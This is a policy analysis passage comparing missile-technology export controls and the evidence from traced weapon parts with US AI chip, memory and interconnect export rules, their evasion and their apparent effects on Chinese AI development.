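Russia seems to have replaced some foreign parts with its own. CAR dated 466 parts from a Kh-69 cruise missile that landed near Kyiv in August 2024, and almost half were Russian. The Russian share rose from 29 per cent of the parts made in 2021 to 90 per cent of those made in 2023. This rise may overstate the speed of substitution, because foreign parts that travel through middlemen take longer to arrive, so the newest parts in a missile will tend to be Russian anyway. By CAR's figures, roughly nine in ten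 of the foreign parts dated from before 2023, so Russia may have been using up old stock.

Iran's Shahed 136 drones depend much more heavily on imports, though they are simpler weapons. Some of the parts are used within months of being made. A voltage converter that a Chinese company made in the second week of January 2023 was in a wrecked drone in Ukraine by 22 April.

Another part links Iran's drones to those of the Houthis, the movement that controls much of northern Yemen. In 2023 CAR found a Japanese part in a Shahed in Ukraine. UN experts had seen the same model in drones used against Saudi Arabia in 2019, and the manufacturer helped establish that the parts came from one batch, sent to a Hong Kong company in 2017. One purchase may therefore have supplied weapons for six years. Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique's *Overcoming current and future challenges linked to missile proliferation*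 (2025) describes how Iran trains allied armed groups to combine simple local parts with more complex ones from Iran. Western export controls affect such groups mainly through their effect on Iran.

### Ordinary electronics and listed goods

Most of this wreckage is weak evidence of how well the MTCR's list works, because many of the parts were never on it. CAR sent manufacturers more than 1,500 requests to trace parts, and companies and governments often replied that no export control had applied to the part when it was sold. Some of the American chips are classified as EAR99, a category meant for low-technology consumer goods, and exporters can send them to most countries without a licence.

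Catch-all rules could in principle have stopped some of these sales, but only if the exporter knew what the buyer wanted the part for. A European company whose signal relay turned up in a North Korean missile in December 2024 said it didn't know because the relay has many civilian uses and no serial number, and several distributors sell it to buyers the company cannot identify.

In another case, CAR traced two navigation parts from North Korean missiles fired in 2024 to a different European manufacturer. The manufacturer had made one in November 2017 and the other in March 2021, and had exported each to a distributor in Hong Kong within about a month of making it. The distributor's records named three Chinese wholesalers as the customers, one of which had long-standing ties to North Korea. The exports from Europe were legal, so the failure came further down the supply chain. Elsewhere, CAR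 found that hundreds of supply chains for parts from different manufacturers led to a handful of large distributors, which suggests that governments could do more by watching those distributors than by adding chips to a control list.

In February 2024 the G7 and the European Union updated their Common High Priority List, which covers 50 customs categories of goods that Russia's arms makers want. The list covers more than 90 per cent of the parts that CAR checked in three types of weapon. This close match is not surprising, because the list is based partly on what investigators had already found in Russian weapons.

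Closing one market has mostly sent buyers to another. KB Navis, a Russian company that makes satellite navigation units for missiles, bought equipment in Europe until Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Those purchases then stopped immediately, and its trade with a company in China grew. The controls changed where KB Navis bought equipment, but without its prices or production figures, we can't tell how much the change raised its costs or reduced its output.

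Goods on the MTCR's list, such as gyroscopes and solid-fuel oxidiser, appear more often in court cases and sanctions notices than in wreckage. Most of the recent notices concern Iran.

### Propellant and machines for Iran

Iran's solid-fuel missiles need large amounts of ammonium perchlorate, an oxidiser on the MTCR's list. Iran makes it from chemicals it buys abroad. According to the U.S. Treasury's sanctions notice *Treasury Disrupts Iran’s Transnational Missile and UAV Procurement Networks* (2025), a three-person partnership has arranged the shipment of hundreds of tonnes of ingredients from China since 2023 for Parchin Chemical Industries, part of Iran's state arms industry. The notice covers 32 people and companies in eight countries and territories. The Treasury published little evidence for its accusations, and it is part of a government that wants to stop the trade.

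The main ingredients were sodium chlorate and sodium perchlorate. Manufacturers convert the chlorate into the perchlorate, and the perchlorate into ammonium perchlorate, an oxidiser. The Treasury describes only ammonium perchlorate as MTCR-controlled. A tonne of either ingredient makes about a tonne of oxidiser if nothing goes to waste, and oxidiser makes up around 70 per cent of a typical solid propellant. A hundred tonnes of ingredients could make about 140 tonnes of propellant, enough for 37 motors the size of the Condor II's.

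Shipments this large are dangerous to store. In April 2025 a shipment exploded at the port of Bandar Abbas, killing dozens of people and injuring more than 1,000, as The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Iran's Rocket Fuel Supply Chain* reports. The trade apparently continued. In December 2025 the U.S. Treasury sanctioned a company whose owner had bought dozens of tonnes of sodium perchlorate for Parchin, and in April 2026 it sanctioned a Turkish supplier to that company.

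Iran's purchases have shifted towards goods from earlier stages of production. *How Iran can still build missiles* (Croucher, 2026) covers American sanctions and court records since 2005. From 2007 to 2013, Iranian buyers sought American carbon fibre. By January 2016 a network was buying for a production line, and in May 2025 the Treasury sanctioned Chinese companies for helping Iran make its own fibre. The pattern was similar for gyroscopes. In July 2024 the Treasury sanctioned a front company in Beijing that bought them, and in June 2025 it sanctioned a ship carrying a machine for making them. The Treasury later suspected that the ship had changed its name to hide the delivery.

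A machine that makes gyroscopes is a much better purchase than the gyroscopes themselves because it can produce them for years. Refusing Iran a machine could therefore do more damage to its missile programme than refusing it a box of gyroscopes, but governments have only one chance to stop the sale. They have more chances to disrupt a chemical plant, which needs new ingredients every month. Iran may have moved towards buying machines because controls had made finished parts too hard to buy, much as India learned to make some of its own, or simply because its engineers were ready to use them.

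The United States and Israel bombed Iran's missile industry from February to April 2026, which makes the newest evidence hard to interpret. Croucher cites a Western official who thinks Iran is making up to 50 missiles a month, about half its rate before the war. Lamson (2026), in *Iran Faces Severe Challenges to Rebuild Missile and Drone Production*, thinks Iran is probably assembling them from finished parts it had before the bombing. He estimates it could have enough for hundreds or even thousands of missiles and drones. If so, the production rate will be weak evidence of whether import controls are working until the stock runs low. The strikes also hit plants that made carbon fibre, so Iran may have to go back to buying it.

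Electronics still seem to be reaching Iran. China sent about 1,300 air shipments of dual-use parts to Iran's Defence Ministry in the first half of 2026, according to The Times of Israel's *China sent Iran 1,300 shipments of drone, missile components this year*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report based on Iranian customs data. The shipments included GPS devices, electric motors and aircraft engine parts. An American naval blockade had restricted trade by sea, and one Iranian airline increased its flights from China from four a week to around 27. Aircraft can carry chips far more easily than hundreds of tonnes of oxidiser, so the blockade has probably reduced the supply of propellant more than that of guidance parts. China says it strictly controls dual-use exports and denies fuelling the war.

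### How members applied the rules

Some of the failures began inside member governments. Bowen reports that in January 1989 a Pentagon official complained that two years of effort had not persuaded the Commerce Department to put propellant mixers under the regime's controls. The department, which also promotes American exports, licensed dual-use goods. American officials had stopped one shipment of mixers to Iraq three months earlier, so they could act in a particular case while they disagreed about the general rule.

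The State Department was supposed to settle such disagreements at interagency meetings. The Pentagon thought these meetings dealt in "philosophical rather than case discussions". A Commerce official found them useful for sharing information but said they never reached substantive decisions. These complaints came from within the government that had proposed the regime and pressed others to join.

Members have also been slow to tell one another about export refusals. In 2002 the General Accounting Office found that 65 per cent of them were not reporting refusals on time. The Arms Control Association says slow or missing reports remained a problem afterwards. The no-undercut rule depends on these reports, because a government that never hears of a refusal may approve the same sale in good faith. The association suggests members share their approvals too, which would make it easier to spot a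 buyer who is collecting parts from several countries.

### Evidence of a leak or of dependence

Critics of export controls treat a foreign part found in a missile as a leak. Supporters reply that the programme still can't do without imports, and that it probably pays more and waits longer for them. Karp and Rubin's disagreement about Iran is partly about which of these points matters more. Both can be right, since a programme can depend on foreign parts and still get all the parts it needs.

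Using a foreign part does not prove that the programme needs it. In Russia's Kh-69 missile, 30 of 39 transistors of one common type were Russian, but only 20 of 71 voltage regulators were. Russia could evidently make both. It may have imported most of the regulators because its factories made too few, or because the foreign ones were better or cheaper.

CAR traced 81 parts from North Korean missiles and found that 42 were fake or probably fake. Sokolin (2026), in *North Korea turning to knock-off parts for missiles used in Ukraine*, reports that this suggests sanctions are limiting the country's access to the originals. The counterfeits are the best recent evidence that controls have some effect, since a buyer who could buy freely from the manufacturer would have little reason to risk a fake.

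But the 52 per cent figure probably doesn't apply to all the parts in these missiles. Investigators have good reason to ask about parts that look odd, and a company may be quicker to report a fake than to admit that its product reached North Korea. CAR would also need to know how common fakes are among civilian buyers in the same markets.

Militarnyi suggests that uncertified parts help explain why so many North Korean missiles missed in early 2024. Such parts may have contributed, but they didn't stop the missiles from improving. CAR found counterfeit transistors in a missile fired in December 2024, and by February 2025 Ukrainian sources were reporting much better accuracy.

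All this evidence is also biased, because a successful refusal leaves almost no trace. Suppose a country orders 1,000 gyroscopes abroad, governments stop 900 of them, and the other 100 go into missiles. Every gyroscope in the wreckage would be foreign, just as it would be if governments had stopped none. We therefore can't use the share of foreign parts in a missile to work out how many orders failed.

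Some kinds of part are also easier than others to find and identify in wreckage. Chips are small, numerous and have printed labels, while propellant burns. A count of recovered parts gives a ten-cent resistor the same weight as a gyroscope, and it leaves out the machines used to make the motor.

Court cases and sanctions notices cover chemicals and machines better, but they can appear many years late. These examples come from Croucher's case file on Iran.

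| Goods | Years of buying or attempted buying | First public action listed |
|---|---|---|
| High-speed camera, useful in missile tests | 2005–09 | Charges unsealed in 2023 |
| Carbon fibre | 2007–13 | Guilty plea in 2019 |
| American electronics | 2007–20 | Charges in January 2024 |
| Graphite for missile nose tips | 2019–22 | Charges in May 2023 |
| Propellant ingredients | From 2023 | Sanctions in November 2025 |

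Someone judging the 2009 controls from the public records available in 2010 would have missed the first three networks. Anyone judging today's controls from current public records is presumably missing networks too.

Two kinds of information would correct much of this bias. The first is how many orders governments refused and what the buyers did next, but members send their refusal notices to each other and don't publish them. The second is estimates of how losing a supplier would affect a missile program, which rarely become public. In one that did, American intelligence judged it doubtful that the Condor II could be completed without smuggled nozzle fabric.

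The other is the mark-up that buyers pay. The closest available figure is Mistry's estimate that India spent about 10 per cent more, but that covers parts India learned to make itself, not what smugglers charge. The mark-up matters much more for some goods than for others. If the 290 chips in a North Korean missile normally cost $10 each, paying ten times the price would add about $26,000, which is less than 2 per cent of $1.5 million, the Pentagon's lowest 1998 price for a missile. The same mark-up on a propellant mixer or a machine for making gyroscopes could change what a government decides to build.

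## AI chip and interconnect controls: the rules, the proposals and the results so far

Training an AI model means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, while it processes trillions of words of text. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took 2.79 million hours of chip time, the equivalent of one chip running for 318 years. It used 2,048 chips, enough to finish in about two months. The largest American companies now own far more chips. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) puts that company's total at nearly 1.44 million once the new chips are running, though that counts its whole fleet, not the number working on one model.

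The chips also need a fast interconnect, the links that let them work as one machine. In the simplest arrangement, each group of chips trains on different text, and then all the groups average their corrections to the weights. For a model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, every round of corrections comes to 140 gigabytes (GB). A link that carries 200 GB a second each way moves that in 0.7 seconds, while a gigabit internet connection needs about 19 minutes. Training repeats this exchange many thousands of times. Large models are also split between chips, which have to pass each other partial results within every round, and a chip does no work while it waits for data. The problem grows with the size of the cluster. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers* (Shilov, 2026) lists network congestion and communication overhead among the limits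 on the biggest clusters, some of which no longer fit on one site.

### A computing test and a link test

The American controls on AI chips use numerical thresholds, as the missile regime does with its 500 kg and 300 km. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses dual-use exports, set the first of these thresholds in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It released the rule on 7 October, and the entry for chips took effect on 21 October. A chip needed a licence for export to China if it met two tests at once.

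One test measured computing power. It multiplied the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of those operations, and covered any chip that scored 4,800 or more. A chip scores 4,800 if it does 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. The other test covered chips that could exchange 600 GB a second or more with other chips, counting both directions and excluding transfers to memory. This limit applied to any chip that was "programmable" to reach that speed, so a maker could not comply by slowing the links with a software setting that the buyer might later undo.

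The bureau said that China was using advanced computers to design nuclear weapons and missiles, to speed up military decisions and to run surveillance. It would review most licence applications with a presumption of denial. For the measurements, it used the highest figures the makers claimed in a manual or brochure.

Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training, scored 4,992 for computing power and had links of exactly 600 GB a second. A chip was controlled only if it met both the computing and link-speed thresholds, so Nvidia left the computing power alone, cut the links to 400 GB a second and sold the result in China as the A800. It later did the same with the much faster H100, cutting the links from 900 to 400 GB a second for the Chinese version, the H800. The H800 needed no licence, although it scored more than three times the computing threshold.

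The table applies the bureau's arithmetic to the makers' published specifications.

| Nvidia chip | Computing score | Links, GB a second | Memory bandwidth, GB a second | Treatment for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 | Controlled since October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 | Controlled since October 2022 |
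| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | Legal until April 2025, then licensed |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |

### Density replaces link speed

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security conceded that other chips could provide "nearly comparable" training power to the ones it had controlled. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the test of interconnect speed, so any data-centre chip that scored 4,800 or more needed a licence. The rule was due to take effect on 17 November 2023, but in October the government told Nvidia to apply it to its data-centre chips immediately.

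The same rule renamed the computing score "total processing performance" and added a second measure, performance density, which divides the score by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could have replaced one restricted chip with several small ones that each scored under 4,800. The rule therefore put two more groups of chips under control:

| Tier | Total processing performance | Performance density |
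|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Strictest | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Exporters could still send lower-tier chips to China if they notified the bureau first and it raised no objection within 25 days. The rule exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming chips, unless they scored 4,800 or more.

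These numbers give chip designers very little flexibility. Chip-printing machines can make a single piece of silicon no larger than about 858 square millimetres. A piece that size with a score of 2,400 has a density of 2.8, well inside the lower tier. A data-centre chip made from one piece therefore has to score below 2,400 to avoid the controls altogether. If it scores just below 2,400, it also needs more than 750 square millimetres of silicon to keep its density under 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368 with 814 square millimetres of silicon.

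The H20 had only 15 per cent of the H100's computing power, so in that respect the new thresholds worked. But the rule no longer limited the speed of links between chips, and the H20's links ran at the full 900 GB a second, more than twice the H800's speed.

The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement beyond China and Macau to most countries on three American lists, which cover national security concerns, missile technology concerns and arms embargoes. The bureau made the change partly because Chinese companies had been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. For newly added countries not under an arms embargo, it would approve licences by default unless the buyer's headquarters or parent company was in China, Macau or another embargoed country.

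In the 43 public comments on the 2022 rule, one commenter thought only a small group of specialists could understand it, and others asked for longer notice. The bureau answered that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. Those buyers still had about a year to stockpile the A800 and H800 before the bureau decided that those chips were also too capable to sell to them.

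### Memory bandwidth

Computing power matters most in training. When a finished model writes an answer, the chip must read a large share of the weights from memory for every word or part of a word, and memory speed often limits how fast the model can write. The H20's memory was faster than the H100's, so it was much better for running models than one would expect from its computing score.

In December 2024 the bureau began controlling exports of high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked in layers and mounted beside the processor. Three companies, two South Korean and one American, made most of it. The rule covers stacks with a bandwidth above 2 GB a second per square millimetre of their area. It was aimed at Chinese chipmakers, who could design an accelerator but had to import the memory. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence too, because of its memory bandwidth,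 its link speed or both together. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly in unsold stock and purchase commitments. By August the government had agreed to license the H20 in return for 15 per cent of the revenue.

### H200 sales to China

President Trump loosened the policy further on 8 December 2025. He announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, and its rival AMD the comparable MI325X, if they paid the US government a 25 per cent fee, according to a legal briefing on JD Supra. The H200 has the same computing power as the H100 but faster memory.

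The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second. The computing limit is more than four times the 2022 threshold. The MI325X scores about 20,900 by AMD's specifications, so the bureau seems to have set the limit just above the chips it had already decided to allow.

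The rule sets no limit on interconnect bandwidth. Exporters must report a chip's bandwidth, and an independent American laboratory must confirm it, but the figure does not affect which review the chip gets. The laboratory may test a sample from each batch instead of every chip. This is still a stricter check than in 2022, when the bureau accepted the chip's published specifications.

Several conditions protect American buyers. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American order or take factory capacity from chips for American users. It must also show that the total computing power of the product sent to China is no more than half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. Shipments are counted from the product's first American sale, so the allowance grows as American customers buy more. There are also limits on Chinese buyers, who must not rent the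 chips to military users. Those that rent out computing need permission to pass model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a bureau statement that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". But Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, noted that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had said China was "rejecting" the chip. The bureau expected only about 100 more licence applications a year. One application can cover thousands of chips, so this figure is a poor guide to sales volume.

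The rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites outside China, so a Chinese company had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia.

### Rented chips and overseas data centres

A Chinese company that could not import a chip could usually rent time on one abroad. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. The controls on hardware therefore did not cover its use by remote customers. In its 2023 rule, the bureau acknowledged that Chinese companies were using data centres abroad and asked for comments on how to respond.

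After three years, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced an interim final rule that, unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council had written. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's guide, explains the rule. A supplier anywhere in the world needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. Significant means a combined total processing performance of more than 12 million. The limit applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones, meaning sites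 networked to share work and data as a unified whole. It also applies if the owner starts serving such customers after the chips have arrived. Data centres that already serve them have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The threshold of 12 million equals about 758 H200s. The 2,048 H800s that trained DeepSeek-V3 total 32 million, so the rule would have applied to a data centre renting out that cluster. But a company that rented just under the limit could do the same amount of computing in about five months instead of two. The threshold seems to have been set to stop Chinese companies from training the largest models abroad, while still letting them train smaller ones and run ordinary services.

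If American customers had bought a million H200s, the January rule's cap would let the bureau license up to 500,000 for China. That many chips would have about 660 times the computing power that triggers the November rule abroad. The two rules can be reconciled if the aim is to choose and record which chips Chinese companies use, but much less easily if it is to limit how much computing power China has.

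The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company. According to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, the commerce secretary had found a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent to these countries would end up elsewhere. The November rule also formally abolished most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the only American export control on model weights. The Biden administration had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, in January 2025, but the Trump administration never enforced it.

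No results are available yet. One clear weakness is that an operator could try to avoid the rule by dividing a large Chinese customer's work among sites that it keeps formally unconnected. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether regulators might count them together, and whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers. The supplier's duty also depends on what it knows, so enforcement will depend on how thoroughly the bureau expects it to investigate.

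### Location checks, machine controls and fixed groups of chips

Three proposals would go further. Two are bills in Congress and the third is a research idea, and none is in force.

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require controlled chips to be able to verify their location and exporters to report any that turned up in the wrong place. One way to check location is for a trusted server to send the chip a message that only that chip can answer, then time the reply, which a smuggler could delay but not speed up. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets its answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 km. A chip on the Chinese island of Hainan, about 2,000 km away, could not reply that fast.

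The location check only works if it is repeated. A chip that stops replying may be in China, switched off or behind a strict firewall, and the bureau would need inspectors to find out which. Nvidia opposes built-in controls that could disable a chip, arguing that hackers would exploit them. Chinese regulators questioned the company in July 2025 about supposed tracking features in the H20. But by December 2025 Nvidia had built location software that customers can choose to install, so the technical obstacle to location checks looks small.

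The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in 2026, concerns the machines that make chips. American rules have restricted these machines since October 2022, but Dutch and Japanese companies make several of the most important ones, and their governments' rules are looser in places. The bill would press those governments to match American limits on sales and servicing, and would extend American controls to the foreign machines if the governments refused. The machines need regular spare parts and visits from the maker's engineers, so limits on servicing, unlike a ban on new sales, could affect machines that China already has.

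The third proposal, from a 2024 RAND Corporation working paper by Kulp and colleagues, is to build chips that link at full speed only with a fixed group of partners chosen at the factory. A buyer could use the group for ordinary work but could not combine many groups into a large training cluster. This would avoid the weakness of the 2022 link test, which slowed every link a little but did not limit how many chips a buyer could join. Designers would have to make the lock hard to break, and the group size would need revising as training methods changed. Nobody is known to sell an accelerator with such a lock.

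### How DeepSeek worked around slow links

The best evidence on the 2022 interconnect threshold is DeepSeek's *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025), written by engineers the rule was meant to hinder. It describes how the company trained its model on H800s and which design choices the chips' slower links forced it to make.

The engineers gave up tensor parallelism in training because it was too slow over the H800's links. This common method splits each calculation among several chips, which must constantly exchange results. They divided the model by layers instead, and scheduled the work so that chips computed on one batch of text while sending data for another. They also fitted each eight-chip server with eight fast network cards, so that better links between servers would make up for the slow ones inside.

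DeepSeek also changed the model's design. V3 is a mixture of experts, which means that each fragment of text passes through only some of the model's sub-networks, called experts. V3 uses eight of 256 for each fragment, and these could be spread over eight servers. DeepSeek put one group of experts on each server and limited each fragment to experts on at most four servers. Data then had to cross the slower network between servers at most four times instead of eight, and the links inside each server carried it to the selected experts. Sending the data in an 8-bit format halved the volume again.

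These measures used up to 20 of the H800's 132 processing units, about 15 per cent of the chip, to move data instead of training the model. In its paper, the company asks hardware makers to build a separate component for this job. DeepSeek also had to pay for the extra network cards and months of skilled engineering, but it published no figure for either.

The link limit therefore hampered DeepSeek but did not prevent it from training a model close to the best of its time. The size of the effect is hard to estimate because some of these techniques save money on any chip, so DeepSeek might have adopted them with H100s as well. Mixture-of-experts models were already spreading, and according to the paper, V3 needs about a tenth as much computing for each fragment of text as a large conventional model from Meta. A fair estimate would require comparing DeepSeek's training run with one by the same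 team on H100s, and nobody has published such a comparison.

### Training across distant sites

Other researchers have tried to reduce the need for fast links between sites. In DiLoCo, a method that Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps before the sites combine their updates. In tests with eight groups of chips, DiLoCo matched ordinary training while exchanging 500 times less data. The models tested were small, with at most 400 million weights.

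In 2024 the American start-up Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on up to 112 H100s spread over three continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. The chips spent at least 83 per cent of their time computing. But training DeepSeek-V3 took about 55 times as much computing, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active weight for each fragment of text.

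The method helps much more between sites than within them. Every site still has to hold a full copy of the model, and if the model is too big for one chip, the chips at that site need fast links to share it. A company that rents several medium-sized data centres could therefore gain a lot, while a country with slow chip-to-chip links would gain little. This matters for the November rule, because it is unclear whether two sites that exchange data once every few hours are "linked". Shilov reports that the American companies Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks that join data centres in different regions, so the tools for splitting up a training run are likely to improve whatever China does.

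### Huawei's output

China's main alternative to Nvidia's chips is Huawei's Ascend series. Nobody outside Huawei can count the chips it makes, and the published production figures are all estimates or plans. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the 910C, in 2026. For comparison, Morales reports that SpaceXAI alone planned to add 660,000 accelerators in 2026.

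Huawei got part of its supply by evading the controls. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that, according to government officials, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made more than two million pieces of Ascend silicon for front companies, and that Huawei now had them all. A 910C uses two pieces, so this was enough for as many as a million chips, less those spoiled in assembly. Early output figures may therefore reflect how fast Huawei could assemble its stockpile more than what Chinese factories could make. High-bandwidth memory is another limit, since Huawei had been relying partly on foreign stacks bought before the December 2024 rule. It announced in September 2025 that it would start using its own memory.

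Huawei makes up for weaker chips with better links between them. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 of its 910C chips by optical cable into a single system. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that the system had nearly twice the computing power of Nvidia's comparable 72-chip system but used about four times as much electricity. China has plenty of electricity, so using more of it is easier than waiting for better chip factories. A control on foreign interconnect would have little effect on Huawei, because it designs its own. However, its system needs more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's, and Huawei is short of chips.

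### Diverted chips

Estimates of smuggling vary widely. In a June 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. They based this on press reports, resellers' claims and assumptions about how much trade such reports miss. Even 10,000 chips would be enough for almost five clusters the size of the one that trained DeepSeek-V3.

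Court cases give firmer figures but cover only part of the trade. On 8 December 2025, the day the president announced the H200 sales, the Justice Department revealed a case against a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. The Financial Times had reported that July that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in three months. The figures may differ because prosecutors find only a small share of the trade or because the newspaper's figure is too high, and no public evidence shows which.

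The largest suspected case is still open. Johnson cites reports that a company called Megaspeed made deals worth $12 billion for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. The $12 billion is the value of the deals, not an estimate of what was smuggled. Chips that served Chinese customers from a data centre outside China could have been legal before November 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have asked for records to find out whether officials mishandled the investigation.

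That distinction affects any total of Chinese companies' computing power. Smuggled chips, rented chips and licensed H20s all add to it, but only the licensed H20s leave a clear record with the American government. The November rule should also produce records of large rentals, if operators apply for licences.

### The gap between Chinese and American models

The performance of finished models is easier to measure, because anyone can run the same tests on every public model. Epoch AI, a research group, calculated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind.

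The gap in months is an estimate based on measured scores, and it depends on which tests a researcher uses and how they combine them. It also covers only released models. American companies hold back some of their strongest models, which would make the real gap wider, while Chinese companies can narrow the measured gap by distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers. Test scores also don't measure how many people a company can serve. If the controls mostly limit the number of chips in China, the effect might appear first as slow services, rationed access and fewer experiments, none of which lowers a current model's score.

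DeepSeek trained V3 largely with chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China at the time, so its success in 2024 was poor evidence that the stricter 2023 rule had failed. Since then Chinese companies have had access to the H20 for part of the time, as well as chips rented abroad, smuggled chips and a growing supply from Huawei. A steady American lead over those years could mean that the controls held China back by a roughly constant amount, or that they made little difference and the lead came from money, talent and an early start.

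## How far the missile record carries over to AI chips

The missile regime tries to keep a whole class of weapon from many possible buyers, most of them poor or middle-sized countries. American chip controls mainly target China, the world's second-largest economy. The goods also differ. The table compares the two kinds of control on seven features, and its last column gives a rough judgement of whether each difference makes chips easier or harder to control than missile parts.

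| Feature | Missile parts | AI chips | Controlling chips is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of suppliers | Many firms in dozens of countries, some outside the regime | A few designers, most of them using one Taiwanese manufacturer | Easier |
| Difficulty of home production | Five to ten years for a Scud-type missile, longer for advanced parts | China's leading maker is about four years behind a moving target | Easier for now |
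| Civilian market | Small for propellant mixers, huge for electronics | Huge and growing | Harder |
| Speed of improvement | Slow, so a 1962 design is still useful | Very fast, so both old chips and old thresholds lose value | Mixed |
| Target's resources | Usually limited in money, industry or both | Ample in both | Harder |
| Supplier coalition | 35 governments with a shared list and no penalties | Mostly American law, with uneven support from a few allies | Mixed |
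| Copying the finished product | Impossible without building each missile | Impossible for chips, easy for the models they train | Harder |

### Few suppliers and a rich buyer

Very few companies can make a good AI accelerator. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Nvidia will make about 6 million AI chips in 2026 and Huawei about 1.5 million. Nvidia's chip is also about seven times as fast, so Nvidia's total output has roughly 25 times as much computing power. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay around four years behind until 2030, because it can't buy the machines that print the densest chips and China probably won't have its own before then.

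A missile programme has an easier target than a chip company because old missile designs stay useful for longer. A country can take ten years to copy the Scud and still end up with a usable missile, but if a company took that long to copy an Nvidia chip, its rivals would have long since stopped selling chips like it.

Nvidia and Broadcom are both large suppliers of AI chips, and both are American, so the same law covers them. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU accelerators, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. The missile regime had a much worse problem with North Korea, which sold missiles without belonging to it. Huawei is the closest equivalent in AI chips, but it doesn't yet have enough chips to supply China.

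China's wealth makes the controls harder to sustain, though its AI companies spend less than American ones. Brookings, an American think tank, says Chinese developers lack computing power because of both export controls and limited capital. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. As with Argentina's Condor II, it is hard to separate the effect of the controls from the effect of limited money, since a company that can't buy the best chips also has less reason to raise money for them.

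*The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies*, a University of Maryland study by Gallagher, Rand and colleagues (2023), discusses some of the features in the table. They argue that governments may be able to control hardware if a critical part has only a few sources, but will probably fail to deny access to something made almost entirely of software. By that standard, chips are a good candidate for controls and trained models are a bad one. They also say that the most powerful stakeholders would consider controls on AI neither feasible nor desirable, but that judgement concerned AI as a whole and seems too pessimistic about chips.

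### Why a small leak of chips does less harm

A state that plans to build fifty missiles needs fifty good guidance sets, plus some for tests and spares. If smugglers bring in a hundred, it has enough. AI companies keep finding uses for more chips, so the same kind of smuggling helps them less.

One estimate put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at about 140,000. If all of them were H100s, they had as much computing power as the chips Broadcom shipped in about six days in the third quarter of 2026. Comparing different years makes the smuggling look smaller than it was at the time, but it also shows how quickly a smuggled stockpile loses importance.

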